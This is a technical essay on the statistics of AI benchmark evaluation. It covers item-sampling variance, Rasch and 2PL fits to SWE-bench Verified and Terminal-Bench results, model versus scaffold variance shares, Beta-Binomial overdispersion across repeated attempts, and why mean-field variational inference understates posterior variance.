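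An error bar that omits item-sampling variance understates the uncertainty about a model's level, which is the failure to look for in the mean-field approximation. But when two models' error bars include this variance, they overstate the uncertainty about which model is better. This is relevant to CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, where the gap was 51 points and combining the two intervals gave plus or minus 54. If both intervals contained a shared item-sampling part of just over 12 points in each, removing it would bring the interval for the difference below 51, and the gap would be significant.

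Real results show the same effect. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, with models as fixed effects and questions as random ones. The models' accuracies ran from 23.8% to 29.1%. The first analysis included a random effect for each question's subject but none for the question itself, and gave a standard error of 1.57 percentage points for the difference between two models. Adding the question effect cut this to 1.30, close to the 1.28 calculated directly from question-by-question differences. About 30% of the apparent error variance came from question difficulty that both models shared.

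The ranking remained uncertain despite this gain in precision. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly in the question-by-question tests, and only three did after correction for multiple comparisons.

Some errors do not cancel, and adding items does not shrink them. For example, a language model that grades the answers may favour one system's style over another's. *Ask Which, Not How Good* treats the judges as a further random factor and shows that this part of the error shrinks only when more judges are added.

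### Accuracy on this benchmark and on others like it

NIST's February 2026 report, AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the analysis covered 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). NIST used generalized linear mixed models, which can contain both fixed and random effects. The Rasch model with crossed random effects belongs to this family.

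NIST observes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This seems at first to conflict with the cancellation above, because if difficulty drops out of the comparison, a new set of items should not affect it.

This is because only the difficulty common to all models cancels out. One model may reliably solve an item that another reliably fails, while the reverse happens on a different item, which statisticians call an interaction between model and item. Suppose two models always give the same answer to the same question, and both attempt 200 items. Model A alone solves 40 of them, B alone solves 30, and they agree on the rest. A's benchmark accuracy is five percentage points higher, with no uncertainty. But the disagreements would differ on another 200 items. The standard error of the difference in generalized accuracy is 4.2 points, so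 its 95% interval runs from about -3 to +13.

In the formula for the difference, s2 therefore has two parts: the interaction, s2_int, and the variation between repeated runs, s2_run. With r runs per item,

error variance of the difference in benchmark accuracy = 2 × s2_run/(J × r)

error variance of the difference in generalized accuracy = 2 × (s2_int + s2_run/r)/J

Repeated runs shrink the first part toward zero, but the second never falls below 2 × s2_int/J. With only one run per item, the analyst cannot tell the two parts apart. *DEPART* has the same problem at the level of benchmarks rather than items. It has only one result for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so it cannot separate the three-way interaction from noise and leaves it out.

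In an example from NIST, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each question more consistently from run to run on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from question to question. An evaluator with money for more tests should therefore lean towards new questions for the table task and repeated runs for the logic task.

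The usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of their number, was valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. NIST says this advantage holds only if the mixed model is well specified. The extra precision comes from assumptions such as normally distributed difficulties, and an evaluator who doubts them can use the simple average and accept wider intervals.

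### Small evaluations and HiBayES

Random effects matter most when results are scarce. A single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results in a category, too few for the usual formulas. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such cases. The framework fits hierarchical models, in which the effects at one level are draws from a distribution at the level above, so results in one category also inform the estimates for others. This partial pooling produces the shrinkage described above.

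In one example, the institute ran four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task. It then fitted effects for the AI model, the task, the task's difficulty level and the amount of reasoning. On most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A statistical model that gave each combination of AI model, task and reasoning level its own random deviation predicted the results better than one that only added up the effects. This is further evidence that interactions between models and items are too large to ignore on agent benchmarks.

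In another example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging over all the answers gives about 78%, mainly because there happened to be more reasoning items. The hierarchical model gives a more sensible estimate, halfway between the two domains and with a wide interval. But two domains provide very little information about how much domains vary in general, so the result depends strongly on the prior. The prior in this example favours differences of around 0.1 logits, while the two domains are 1.8 logits apart. Anyone predicting performance in a third domain should also try wider priors.

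The framework's rule for comparing models is less convincing. It treats two models as equivalent when one's 95% interval lies inside the other's. A model with only a few results has an interval wide enough to contain most others, so it can be classed as equivalent to them just because it has little data. The rule also compares the models' separate ability levels, so it doesn't account for the item difficulty that cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The same fit gives a posterior for the difference in ability, which avoids both problems.

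### Are benchmark items and AI models random samples?

Benchmark authors write items, collect them from exams or choose them because they look hard, rather than drawing them at random from a list of all possible items. De Boeck concedes that test items, unlike people, do not exist before someone "draws" them. He answers that writing items to a specification is formally the same as drawing from the set of items that the specification could produce. This works well for a program that generates arithmetic problems, but less well for a benchmark whose authors had only a vague idea of what they wanted.

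Psycholinguists raised a similar objection to Clark. Schuurman (2011) summarises Raaijmakers and colleagues' argument that experimenters often match words across conditions instead of sampling them independently, and that careful matching removes most of the bias. When all models on a leaderboard answer the same items, the matching is perfect, so comparisons between models do not depend on a random sample of difficulties, but they still depend on which model-item interactions the chosen items happen to produce.

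AI models are even further from a random sample. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and notes that many are retrained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting near-copies as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are. If 100 models come from five families of 20, and abilities within a family have a correlation of 0.8, the population mean can be estimated only about as precisely as with six unrelated models. The study also found that who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variance in scores, more than its architecture did.

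The standard reply is that random effects require exchangeability, not random sampling. Exchangeability means that swapping the labels would not change the analyst's probabilities. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) gives the example of hospitals whose names carry no information about their results. If an evaluator has no reason to expect item 17 to be harder than item 305, their difficulties are exchangeable, however the authors came up with the items.

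When the evaluator knows how items or models are grouped, exchangeability within groups is enough. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) gives the example of exam results that are exchangeable among students at the same school but not between schools. *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference* (2015) recommends a hierarchical model for such data when some groups are too small to analyse separately. For AI benchmarks, this means giving each subject and each model family its own random effect, then letting items vary around their subject's effect and models around their family's.

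I take this reply to be right, but it asks a good deal of the evaluator.

The groups have to be known and included in the statistical model. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 AI models than physics or biology questions, so questions from different subjects are not exchangeable. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the AI models, so leaving them out would lose little information. Release dates are also relevant, because newer AI models tend to be stronger.

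The evaluator also has to decide whether the groups are a sample. In De Boeck's questionnaire, accounting for question type cut the variance between questions from 1.28 to 0.16. The item-sampling variance for 24 questions therefore falls from 0.053 to 0.007, but the smaller figure applies only to new questions with the same mix of types. It would be far too small for questions about other kinds of behaviour.

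The same decision can dominate the error bars of an AI leaderboard. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examines a composite score over several benchmarks, including MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects. MMLU contributed 9.0% of the composite's variance when individual questions were resampled and 86.7% when whole subjects were resampled. Both figures are correct, the first for new questions on the same 57 subjects and the second for a different draw of subjects.

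Exchangeability among the tested items justifies shrinkage, but a claim about other items also requires those items to be exchangeable with the tested ones. Choosing items by their results breaks this second condition. For example, random effects fitted to the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report would not have shown that V4 Pro would look weaker on CAISI's suite, because t2_b measures only how much the selected items differ from one another.

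## Does the separation hold on real AI benchmarks?

The evidence so far that the Rasch model can separate ability from difficulty comes mostly from algebra and from simulations that generate results from an item response model. Real results can depart from the Rasch model. Some items may distinguish strong from weak AI models more sharply than others, and an AI model may do well on particular items for reasons other than its overall ability. In agent benchmarks, each row also belongs to a model and a scaffold together, while most leaderboard readers want to know about the model.

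Much of the evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its patch makes the project's hidden tests pass. The maintainers publish every submission's result on every task, so anyone can fit a statistical model to the full matrix.

### Do the items discriminate equally?

Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a Rasch fit to 134 submissions. The lab fitted the model to four fifths of the 67,000 results and used it to predict the remaining fifth. Given a random success and a random failure from that fifth, the model assigned the success the higher probability 94.1% of the time. This share is called the AUC, and guessing would give 50%. The AUC on the data used for fitting was 94.6%, so there was little overfitting.

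The AUC is a weak test of the Rasch model, though. It measures only how well the predictions are ordered, and most of that order comes from some tasks being much easier than others. A statistical model could have the wrong slope for every item and still get a high AUC.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, compared the Rasch and 2PL models on 166 submissions and the 473 tasks that some submissions solved and others failed. The 2PL model scored better on both AIC and BIC, which measure fit with a penalty for extra parameters (lower is better). Its AIC was 50,663 against 53,181 for the Rasch model, and its BIC was 53,607 against 54,656. The tasks therefore discriminate unequally. But the abilities estimated by the two models had a correlation of 0.995, from which Bulut concludes that using the Rasch model changes the ranking little.

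That is fair for the leaderboard as a whole, but less so for submissions with similar abilities. The submissions solved between 0.4% and 79% of the tasks, and almost any two sensible methods will agree closely over such a wide range. In Bulut's main fit, abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits. With a correlation of 0.995 between Rasch and 2PL abilities, the typical discrepancy is a tenth of that standard deviation, or 0.18 logits, while the median standard error of an ability is 0.14. The choice between Rasch and 2PL can therefore matter as much as chance when comparing two submissions that are close together.

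Results on safety benchmarks are similar. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,067 usable items. The items test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers truthfully, or helps with harmless requests that look harmful. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, each with a p-value below 10^-109, and the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. AIC also favoured the 2PL model on every benchmark.

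By BIC, however, the Rasch model was better on seven of the eight. With about 170 models, BIC's penalty is roughly 5 points for each extra parameter, compared with 2 for AIC, and the 2PL model needs one extra parameter per item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the result to this penalty, but another of their checks suggests that the penalty is at least partly justified. They split the models into two halves, fitted a 2PL model to each, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding priors that pull in extreme values raised the figures to 68% and 76%. The items clearly differ in discrimination, but 170 models are too few to establish how much any one item differs, and an evaluator with 30 models will be even less able to tell.

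The choice between the Rasch and 2PL models also has little effect on how items rank by difficulty. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), the rank correlation between the two models' difficulty estimates was 0.989 for coding problems, 0.966 for mathematics and 0.941 for a third domain.

Pooling unlike benchmarks is a bigger problem for the Rasch model than unequal discrimination. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusals, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Abilities on OR-Bench-Hard correlate negatively with those on the other two (-0.67 to -0.77). HarmBench is easy for a cautious model and hard for a permissive one, and the reverse is true of OR-Bench-Hard, so no single set of item difficulties fits both models. A 2PL model can partly account for this by giving the OR-Bench-Hard items negative discriminations,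 but the Rasch model can't, because it gives every item the same positive slope. Across the eight benchmarks, one common factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, and three factors explained 77%. An evaluator can report an ability for each of these benchmarks, but a single "safety ability" would mean little.

### How much of an agent's ability belongs to the model?

For agent benchmarks, Bulut keeps the Rasch model with crossed random effects but splits the ability of each run into parts. A run is one submission, in which a particular model worked in a particular scaffold:

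theta_i = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

All runs of the same model share a model effect, and all runs in the same scaffold share a scaffold effect. The pair effect is whatever remains, such as the extra gain when a scaffold happens to suit one model. These three effects and task difficulty are all random, each with its own variance. If the pair variance is zero, a scaffold adds the same number of logits to every model.

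Bulut fitted this model to 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, submitted between October 2023 and September 2026, and to 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks. The Terminal-Bench runs include 62,682 attempts in total, with five attempts at each task in most runs.

The SWE-bench data needed a lot of cleaning. The same model appeared under several names, and the model was undisclosed for 34 runs. Two other runs had broken files. One had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as failed. Leaving these two runs in would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. Bulut could check only the 41 runs with a reported score, so other errors may remain.

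The next table gives each component's share of the variance in ability. The core contains only runs whose model appears in at least two scaffolds and whose scaffold appears with at least two models. The ranges are 95% intervals from a parametric bootstrap, in which Bulut generated 100 new datasets from the fitted model and refitted the model to each.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
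| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, core of 35 runs | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, core of 98 runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first two rows differ so much because, on SWE-bench, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, the results determine only the sum of their effects. The fit divides that sum in proportion to the estimated variances. If such a run is 2 logits above average, the fit attributes about 1.06 logits to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair, even if the scaffold accounts for the whole difference.

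The core, where models and scaffolds cross, contains information about the split between them. But it has just 10 models and 10 scaffolds, and the interval for the scaffold share includes the 38% from the full data. A test for dropping the scaffold effect was not significant (p = 0.11). Terminal-Bench provides much better evidence, since 29 of its 55 models appear in more than one scaffold and its leaderboard runs every submission through the same harness. The scaffold effect there is clearly present but small.

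These shares depend on which models are included. The model variance is 1.66 across all runs and 5.11 in the SWE-bench core, while the scaffold variance changes much less, from 1.19 to 0.85. If the models in the core had differed by a standard deviation of only 0.5 logits, with the same scaffold and pair effects, the model share would have been 18% instead of 81%. Comparing three frontier models from the same month is closer to that case than to a leaderboard covering three years of progress.

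Results in percentage points show the same pattern. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, a range of 29.8 points, depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in. The top thirty submissions on the leaderboard span only 8.8 points.

### Do model and scaffold effects add up?

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, leave out the pair effect, so an agent's ability is its model's ability plus its scaffold's. This lets them predict how untested combinations will perform, and link leaderboards that share models or scaffolds but few complete agents. They report that the two abilities add without interacting. But Liu and colleagues examined mostly the same SWE-bench submissions and found that which of two scaffolds performs better can depend on the model.

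The evidence for additivity is its predictive accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, the additive formula reached an AUC of 0.930 for agents whose model and scaffold had each appeared elsewhere in the data but never together, compared with 0.852 when predicting from each task's average solve rate. On individual results held out at random, its AUC was within 0.001 of that of a Rasch model that gives every agent its own ability.

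This shows that the formula is useful, but the test could hardly have detected an interaction. Ge and colleagues also tried other formulas on the held-out results. Adding the two abilities gave an AUC of 0.939, and taking the larger or the smaller gave 0.937. Because the AUC barely differs between a sum and a maximum, it is a weak test of additivity. Also, 46 of the 72 scaffolds in their combined data occur only once, and the ability of such a scaffold can absorb any pair effect. They note that scaffolds that appear once with a capable model tend to get high abilities, as one would expect if the split were partly arbitrary.

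Liu and colleagues tested for interactions between scaffold and model. For each contrast, they took two scaffolds and two models for which all four combinations existed, measured the gap between the scaffolds with each model, and subtracted one gap from the other. Six of nine contrasts were significant after correction for multiple tests. For example, an agent from EPAM beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

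A shrinking gap like this is consistent with additivity in logits, since the same advantage in logits adds fewer solved tasks when both scores approach the ceiling. But additivity rules out reversals, and EPAM's agent did better than another scaffold, Agentless, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worse with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o it solved 26% of the tasks, against 38% to 39% for Agentless and AutoCodeRover. The contrast with Agentless is 75.5 tasks.

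However, this reversal depends heavily on one cell. EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and the submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Liu and colleagues used the average, 263. If EPAM had stopped after the first submission, the contrast would have been 10.5 tasks instead of 75.5. Their significance test resamples tasks but not submissions, so the p-value does not reflect the variation between submissions. The simplest explanation may be that EPAM improved its agent between submissions, rather than that the agent suited Claude especially well.

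Bulut's likelihood-ratio tests reject strict additivity on both benchmarks. The pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.31 logits on Terminal-Bench and 0.54 across all SWE-bench runs, where the model effects have a standard deviation of 1.29. An effect of 0.54 logits raises a 50% chance of success to 63%.

A small pair share is compatible with frequent reversals among scaffolds. Suppose we pick two scaffolds and two models at random. If all the effects are normally distributed, the chance that the scaffolds rank differently with the two models is

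arccos(v / (v + v_pair)) / pi

where v is the scaffold variance and v_pair the pair variance. With the variances from the SWE-bench core, 0.85 and 0.31, this is 24%. Now ask how often two models rank differently in two scaffolds. The formula is the same with the model variance of 5.11 in place of v, and the answer is 11%. In the core itself, the order of two models reversed in 2 of 15 comparisons, both times with a small gap. Pair effects are too small to upset most comparisons between models but large enough to upset many between scaffolds, because scaffolds differ less to begin with.

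Terminal-Bench also allows a check on the model effects, because its creators ran many models in one reference scaffold, Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between model abilities estimated from their full data and those estimated from Terminus 2 alone. However, the full data included the Terminus 2 runs, so the two sets of estimates were partly based on the same runs. Bulut removed those runs before estimating the model effects and still found a correlation of 0.95 across 25 models. This is the best evidence that a model effect measures something that carries over from one scaffold to another. Ge and colleagues caution that model effects may carry over less well as developers train models together with their own scaffolds.

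### Predicting a run that nobody has made

If the separation holds, the effects of a model and a scaffold should predict how they will perform together. Bulut first tested this on simulated leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds, where only 30% or 60% of the combinations had been run. The predicted solve rates for the missing combinations were off by about 5 percentage points on average when the pair effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, and by about 14 points when it was 1.0 logits. Adding tasks helped little, because the pair effect of a model and scaffold can't be estimated without running them together.

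The 95% intervals for the missing combinations covered the true ability in 82% to 92% of cases. Bulut attributes the shortfall to the small number of scaffolds. With only six, the standard errors for the scaffold effects understate the uncertainty.

For the real SWE-bench data, Bulut divided the runs into five groups and predicted each group from the other four.

| What the other runs included | Held-out runs | Average error in solve rate | Coverage of 95% intervals |
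|---|---|---|---|
| The same model in the same scaffold | 24 | 4.6 points | 58% |
| The model and the scaffold, but not together | 36 | 7.4 points | 94% |
| Only the model or only the scaffold | 83 | 11.2 points | 96% |
| Neither | 23 | 11.7 points | 100% |

For new combinations, the intervals contained the ability estimated from all 500 tasks about as often as they should. That estimate stands in for the true ability, which is unknown. The predictions were no better than simply using the average score of the same model's other runs, which missed by 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, where scaffolds and models cross more often, knowing the scaffold helped a little, with an error of 4.1 points compared with 4.9 for the same-model average.

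The 58% is more troubling, because repeated submissions of the same pair should be the easiest case. If the errors were roughly normal, 58% coverage would mean that the actual errors were about 2.4 times as large as the standard errors implied, though this estimate is rough because there were only 24 runs. The cause is fairly clear. The interval used the small standard error from the earlier run, as though the new submission were the same agent answering the same tasks. But the new run may have used a different version of the scaffold, had more attempts or had better luck. Liu and colleagues found five pairs with repeated submissions, whose scores differed by 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks.

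The pair effect therefore combines true interaction between model and scaffold, changes that the labels don't record, and variation from run to run. A standard error of 0.14 logits describes one submission and understates the uncertainty in predicting how the same model will perform in the same scaffold next month.

### When repeated attempts agree too often

Bulut's equation also has no term for the interaction between model and item, which would capture a run being unusually good at a particular task. Repeated attempts reveal this interaction. If a model has an even chance of solving a task and each attempt is independent, five attempts will all give the same result only 6% of the time. Agents produce five identical results far more often when each reliably solves some tasks of a given difficulty and reliably fails others.

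Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, extend the Rasch model to allow for this. The ordinary Rasch model treats the number of successes in repeated attempts as binomial, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses with a fixed probability P. The extension first draws a separate success probability for each model-item pair from a distribution with mean P. All attempts by that model at that item then share the drawn value. The result is called a Beta-Binomial distribution, and a single parameter, the concentration kappa, controls how far the drawn probabilities stray from P. For n attempts,

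variance of the share of successes = P × (1 - P)/n × (1 + (n - 1)/(kappa + 1))

When kappa is very large, the last factor is close to 1 and the model reduces to the ordinary Rasch model. When kappa is 1 and n is 5, the variance is three times as large as in the Rasch model. If P is also 50%, all five attempts agree 49% of the time, compared with 6% in the Rasch model.

The extension fitted much better on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. The ranking of agents barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.995, but Buran and Čadek found that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty.

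Repeated attempts can also disagree a good deal. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models search source code for 95 known vulnerabilities, with four identical passes in each of two set-ups. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability, it missed it in at least one of the four passes. Counting the four passes as a single result would therefore discard information. The Beta-Binomial allows for anything between treating the passes as one result and treating them as fully independent, with kappa estimated from the data.

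The Beta-Binomial does not show where the extra variability comes from. Either a lasting strength on one kind of task or a tool that was broken on the day of all five attempts would produce it. Running the attempts on different days would help distinguish these causes.

The effect on error bars can be large. Take a benchmark of 89 tasks with five attempts at each, like Terminal-Bench 2.0, and measure performance in logits. Let the noise variance s2 of a single attempt be 5, which is about right for tasks with a 28% or 72% chance of success, and let the interaction variance be 1. Each model makes 445 attempts, but its 89 interactions are the same in every attempt at a given task. So

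variance of the difference between two models = 2 × (1/89 + 5/445) = 0.045

The two terms in the brackets are equal here. A statistical model that omits the interaction includes only the second term, so it gives a variance of 0.022, half the correct value. The standard error is then 0.15 instead of 0.21, and the nominal 95% intervals cover the true difference about 83% of the time. Computing the posterior exactly does not fix this, because the statistical model itself is wrong.

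The error is a little smaller with continuous scores, because the analyst estimates the noise variance from the data and the estimate rises to about 6 as it absorbs the interaction. The reported variance is then 0.027, which is 60% of the correct figure. This compensation cannot happen in the Rasch model, where the probability of success fixes the noise in a right-or-wrong result.

More attempts make the reported interval narrower and less reliable.

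| Tasks | Attempts per task | Correct variance | Variance without interaction | Coverage of "95%" intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.112 | 93% |
| 89 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 83% |
| 89 | 10 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 74% |
| 178 | 5 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 83% |

The last two rows use the same total number of attempts, but doubling the tasks makes the correct variance a third lower than doubling the attempts per task. All of this applies to claims about other tasks of the same kind. For a claim about these 89 tasks alone, the right variance is 0.022.

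Bulut's Terminal-Bench fit treats the attempts as binomial, so its standard errors for individual abilities are probably too small for claims about other tasks. The variance shares should be affected much less, because an interaction variance of 1, averaged over 89 tasks, adds only 0.011 to the variance between runs, compared with an estimated pair variance of 0.10.

### Ranks, gaps and shares

Over the whole range of a leaderboard, the order of the agents hardly changes when the analyst switches from Rasch to 2PL or adds extra variability between pairs.

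Near the top of SWE-bench Verified, however, the results are often too close to rank submissions reliably. The ten best submissions all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, which leaves 164 to distinguish them. Liu and colleagues compared each of the top thirty with the next one down, and none of the 29 differences was significant. Typically, the two submissions disagreed on 61 tasks and their totals differed by one. With 61 disagreements, a lead must reach about 16 tasks, or half a logit, to be significant. For the leading pairs, Liu and colleagues estimate that the observed gaps would typically be significant only with about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. On the larger SWE-bench Test set, with 2,294 tasks and submissions of much more varied ability, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

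Gaps in ability are less certain than ranks, because unequal discrimination stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. In Liu and colleagues' 2PL fit, the 164 tasks that still separate the top ten agents have an average discrimination of 1.82, while the other tasks average 2.52. A given difference in 2PL ability therefore changes the odds of success less on those 164 tasks, and a Rasch fit will tend to show a smaller gap between top agents than between weaker agents who differ by the same amount. The ratio of the two averages, about 1.4, roughly measures the distortion. A gap of a logit or more between two agents that attempted the same tasks is safe to report as a large difference. But if recent gaps are a third smaller than older ones, the difference could come from this distortion and is not good evidence that progress has slowed.

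The Terminal-Bench results support the claim that differences between models account for most of the spread in ability, as do the SWE-bench core results, though less precisely. The 38% scaffold share from all SWE-bench runs should not be quoted as an estimate of what scaffolds contribute. None of these shares is causal, because developers choose a model and a scaffold together and put more work into some combinations than others. Measuring what a scaffold contributes would require running the same scaffolds with the same models in one harness, several times each, and keeping the result of every attempt.

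## What does a mean-field approximation leave out of the uncertainty?

The intervals in the 89-task example were too narrow because the statistical model had no term for the interaction between models and items. Intervals can also be too narrow when the statistical model is right but the analyst approximates the posterior to save time, often with a mean-field approximation. In a Rasch-type model, the error bar this gives for a model's level can omit most of the item-sampling variance, which is the uncertainty from testing only some of the possible items.

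### Variational inference, step by step

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the prior times the probability of the data, divided by a constant called the evidence. The numerator is easy to calculate for any given abilities and difficulties. The evidence is the integral of that numerator over all possible values of the unknowns. With 20 models and 200 items there are 221 unknowns, counting mu, and no formula gives the integral when each result is only right or wrong.

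The usual way around this is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which approximates the posterior with a long series of random samples. Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016, *Variational Inference*). It is usually faster, but it finds only a distribution close to the posterior, whereas MCMC approaches the exact posterior the longer it runs. In *Streamlined Variational Inference for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects*, Menictas, Di Credico and Wand (2019) fitted a crossed model with groups of 100 and 20. MCMC took about half an hour, and one mean-field method took 0.27 seconds.

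The analyst first chooses a family of distributions that are simple enough to work with, then looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior p. The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q || p) = average under q of (log q - log p)

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The analyst can't compute it, because p contains the unknown evidence. But the evidence is the same for every q, so it makes no difference to which q is best. Leaving it out and reversing the sign gives the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

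ELBO(q) = average under q of log p(unknowns, data) - average under q of log q

log evidence = ELBO(q) + KL(q || p)

The ELBO (evidence lower bound) gets its name from the second line, where it can never exceed the log evidence because the KL divergence is never negative. Changing q to raise the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The first term of the ELBO is high when q concentrates on values that make the data probable and are themselves probable under the prior, and the second term is higher when q is more spread out.

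The mean-field family for the crossed model consists of all distributions of the form

q(mu, theta, b) = q(mu) × q(theta) × q(b)

Here theta stands for all the abilities and b for all the difficulties. Each factor can have any shape, but the three must be independent. The approximation therefore cannot represent a dependence such as "if these items are harder than average for their kind, then mu must be higher than it looks", even though the statistical model implies it.

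Coordinate ascent then improves one factor at a time. If q(theta) and q(b) stay fixed, the best choice for the remaining factor is

q(mu) proportional to exp(average of log p(mu, theta, b, data) over q(theta) and q(b))

This works because the part of the ELBO that depends on q(mu) is minus the KL divergence between q(mu) and the distribution on the right, and that divergence is smallest when the two are equal. The algorithm updates q(theta) and q(b) in the same way and repeats the cycle until the ELBO stops rising. In general it may stop at a local optimum, but Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella (2023) prove in *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* that there is only one optimum when the posterior is normal.

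### Why the means are right and the variances too small

The logarithm of a normal posterior is a quadratic function of the unknowns. For any one unknown z, it is the sum of -c × z^2/2 for some constant c, z multiplied by a linear function of the other unknowns, and terms without z. The coordinate update replaces the other unknowns with their current averages. This changes the linear part but does not change c, so the updated factor is normal with variance 1/c.

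The mean-field variance, 1/c, is the variance z would have if all the other unknowns were known, because fixing them also changes only the linear part.

The mean-field approximation recovers the exact posterior means. Each update sets a factor's mean to its mean under the exact posterior with the other unknowns fixed at their current means. The exact posterior means satisfy all these conditions together, so the algorithm converges to them.

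Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that mean-field never overestimates the variance of an unknown when the posterior is normal. It underestimates at least one variance unless all the unknowns are uncorrelated. With two unknowns of correlation r, mean-field multiplies both variances by 1 - r^2. At a correlation of 0.9, it keeps 19% of each variance, or 44% of each standard deviation. *Weighted Fisher divergence for high-dimensional Gaussian variational inference* (2025) states the same result in terms of the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Mean-field matches the diagonal of the precision matrix but underestimates the variances.

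The family contains a distribution with the correct variances, but the optimisation doesn't find it because a narrower distribution has a lower KL divergence. Blei and colleagues picture the posterior of two correlated unknowns as a long, thin, tilted ellipse. An independent approximation with the correct variances would be a circle that sticks out on both sides of the ellipse, into regions where the posterior is almost zero and log q - log p is very large. At a correlation of 0.9, this circle has a KL divergence of 3.4, compared with 0.8 for the smaller circle that coordinate ascent finds.

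A mean-field approximation understates the variance only of unknowns that are correlated with others. In *Linear Response Methods for Accurate Covariance Estimates from Mean Field Variational Bayes*, Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2015) simulated 100 datasets with two predictors and 30 random effects. They made the first predictor closely related to the variable that multiplied the random effects, and the second unrelated to it. Mean-field understated the uncertainty about the first predictor's coefficient but not about the second's.

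### A complete response matrix

In the crossed model, mu, the abilities and the difficulties are all correlated in the posterior. The consequences are easiest to see when results are continuous scores with normal noise, every model attempts every item and the variances are known:

y_ij = mu + theta_i - b_j + noise

Take I = 20 models, J = 200 items, s2 = 5, t2_theta = 1 and t2_b = 4, with a flat prior on mu. A noise variance of 5 is again roughly that of one right-or-wrong answer, measured in logits. Define

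A = J/s2 + 1/t2_theta = 41

B = I/s2 + 1/t2_b = 4.25

The coordinate updates are then as follows, where the unknowns in the middle column stand for their current means.

| Factor | Updated mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| mu | average of (y_ij - theta_i + b_j) over the whole table | s2/(IJ) = 0.00125 |
| theta_i | (J/s2)/A × average of (y_ij - mu + b_j) over the items | 1/A = 0.0244 |
| b_j | (I/s2)/B × average of (mu + theta_i - y_ij) over the models | 1/B = 0.235 |

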